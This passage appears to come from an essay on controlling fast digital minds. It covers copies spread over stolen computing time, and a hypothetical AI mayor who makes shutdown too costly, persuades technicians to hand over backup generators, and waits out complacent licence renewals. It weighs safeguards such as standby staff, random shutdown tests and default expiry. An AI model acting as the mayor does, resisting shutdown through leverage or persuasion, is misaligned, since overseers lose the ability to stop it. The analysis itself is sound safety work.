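If p is ten and b is two, a human ruler needs 12 years. A ruler with k = 1,000 needs two years and four days, and no further increase in speed could bring the total below two years. The restraint therefore holds at any speed as long as the physical work remains slow and people are free to refuse it. Robots could remove both conditions by building faster and by replacing the people who might refuse, which is Emerson's point about alternatives.

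A mind that can steal computing time may not need to build anything. Eckersley and Sandberg argue that emulation would be comparatively safe if owners could enforce their rights over computing time, but more likely to destabilise international politics if that time were easy to steal. If a mind had copies on thousands of other people's computers, cutting the power to one building would do little to stop it.

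They tentatively favour developing emulation with open methods and open-source software, because some arguments suggest that computers can be made secure. But they warn that openness might make matters worse if insecurity is deep and unavoidable. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems during its delay. This supports both concern and hope, because a company with strong reasons to protect its computers had left many weaknesses in them but was able to find them. However, an intruder may need only one gap, so a defender has to close nearly all of them.

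### How could a mind bargain its way free?

People may become unwilling to cut a fast mind's electricity if they depend on its work. Suppose such a mind is mayor, and runs the city's hospitals, payroll and traffic lights so well that switching her off would cost $10 million a day. If her abuses cost $1 million a day, the city would lose money by switching her off unless it had a replacement ready. She would still need the city's electricity, but the threat to cut it would not be credible. Keeping staff who could take over would make the threat credible again, and the city could test them by switching her off on a few random days each year. However, it would have to pay these staff even while it didn't need them, and a council looking for savings might cut them first.

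She could also offer her suppliers favours or persuade them that she deserved more freedom. If any one of 50 technicians could give her control of the backup generators, and she had a 2% chance of winning over each, she would have about a 64% chance of success. If three particular people all had to agree, the chance would fall to eight in a million. These figures assume that winning over one person does not make the others easier to win over.

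The reverse arrangement makes sense for shutting her down. If any of several officials could cut the power alone, she would have to win over all of them to stay on. But one official could then shut down the city's services by mistake or out of spite, so the council would need to let others restart her after a short review.

The law could also make stopping the mayor the default, by having her licence to run expire every month unless the council voted to renew it. She could not protect herself by delaying or dividing the council, because she would stop if it reached no decision. She would need its active consent, which she could seek honestly by governing well. But at k = 1,000 she would have 83 subjective years to prepare for each vote, and after a few hundred uneventful renewals the councillors might approve the next one without reading the file.
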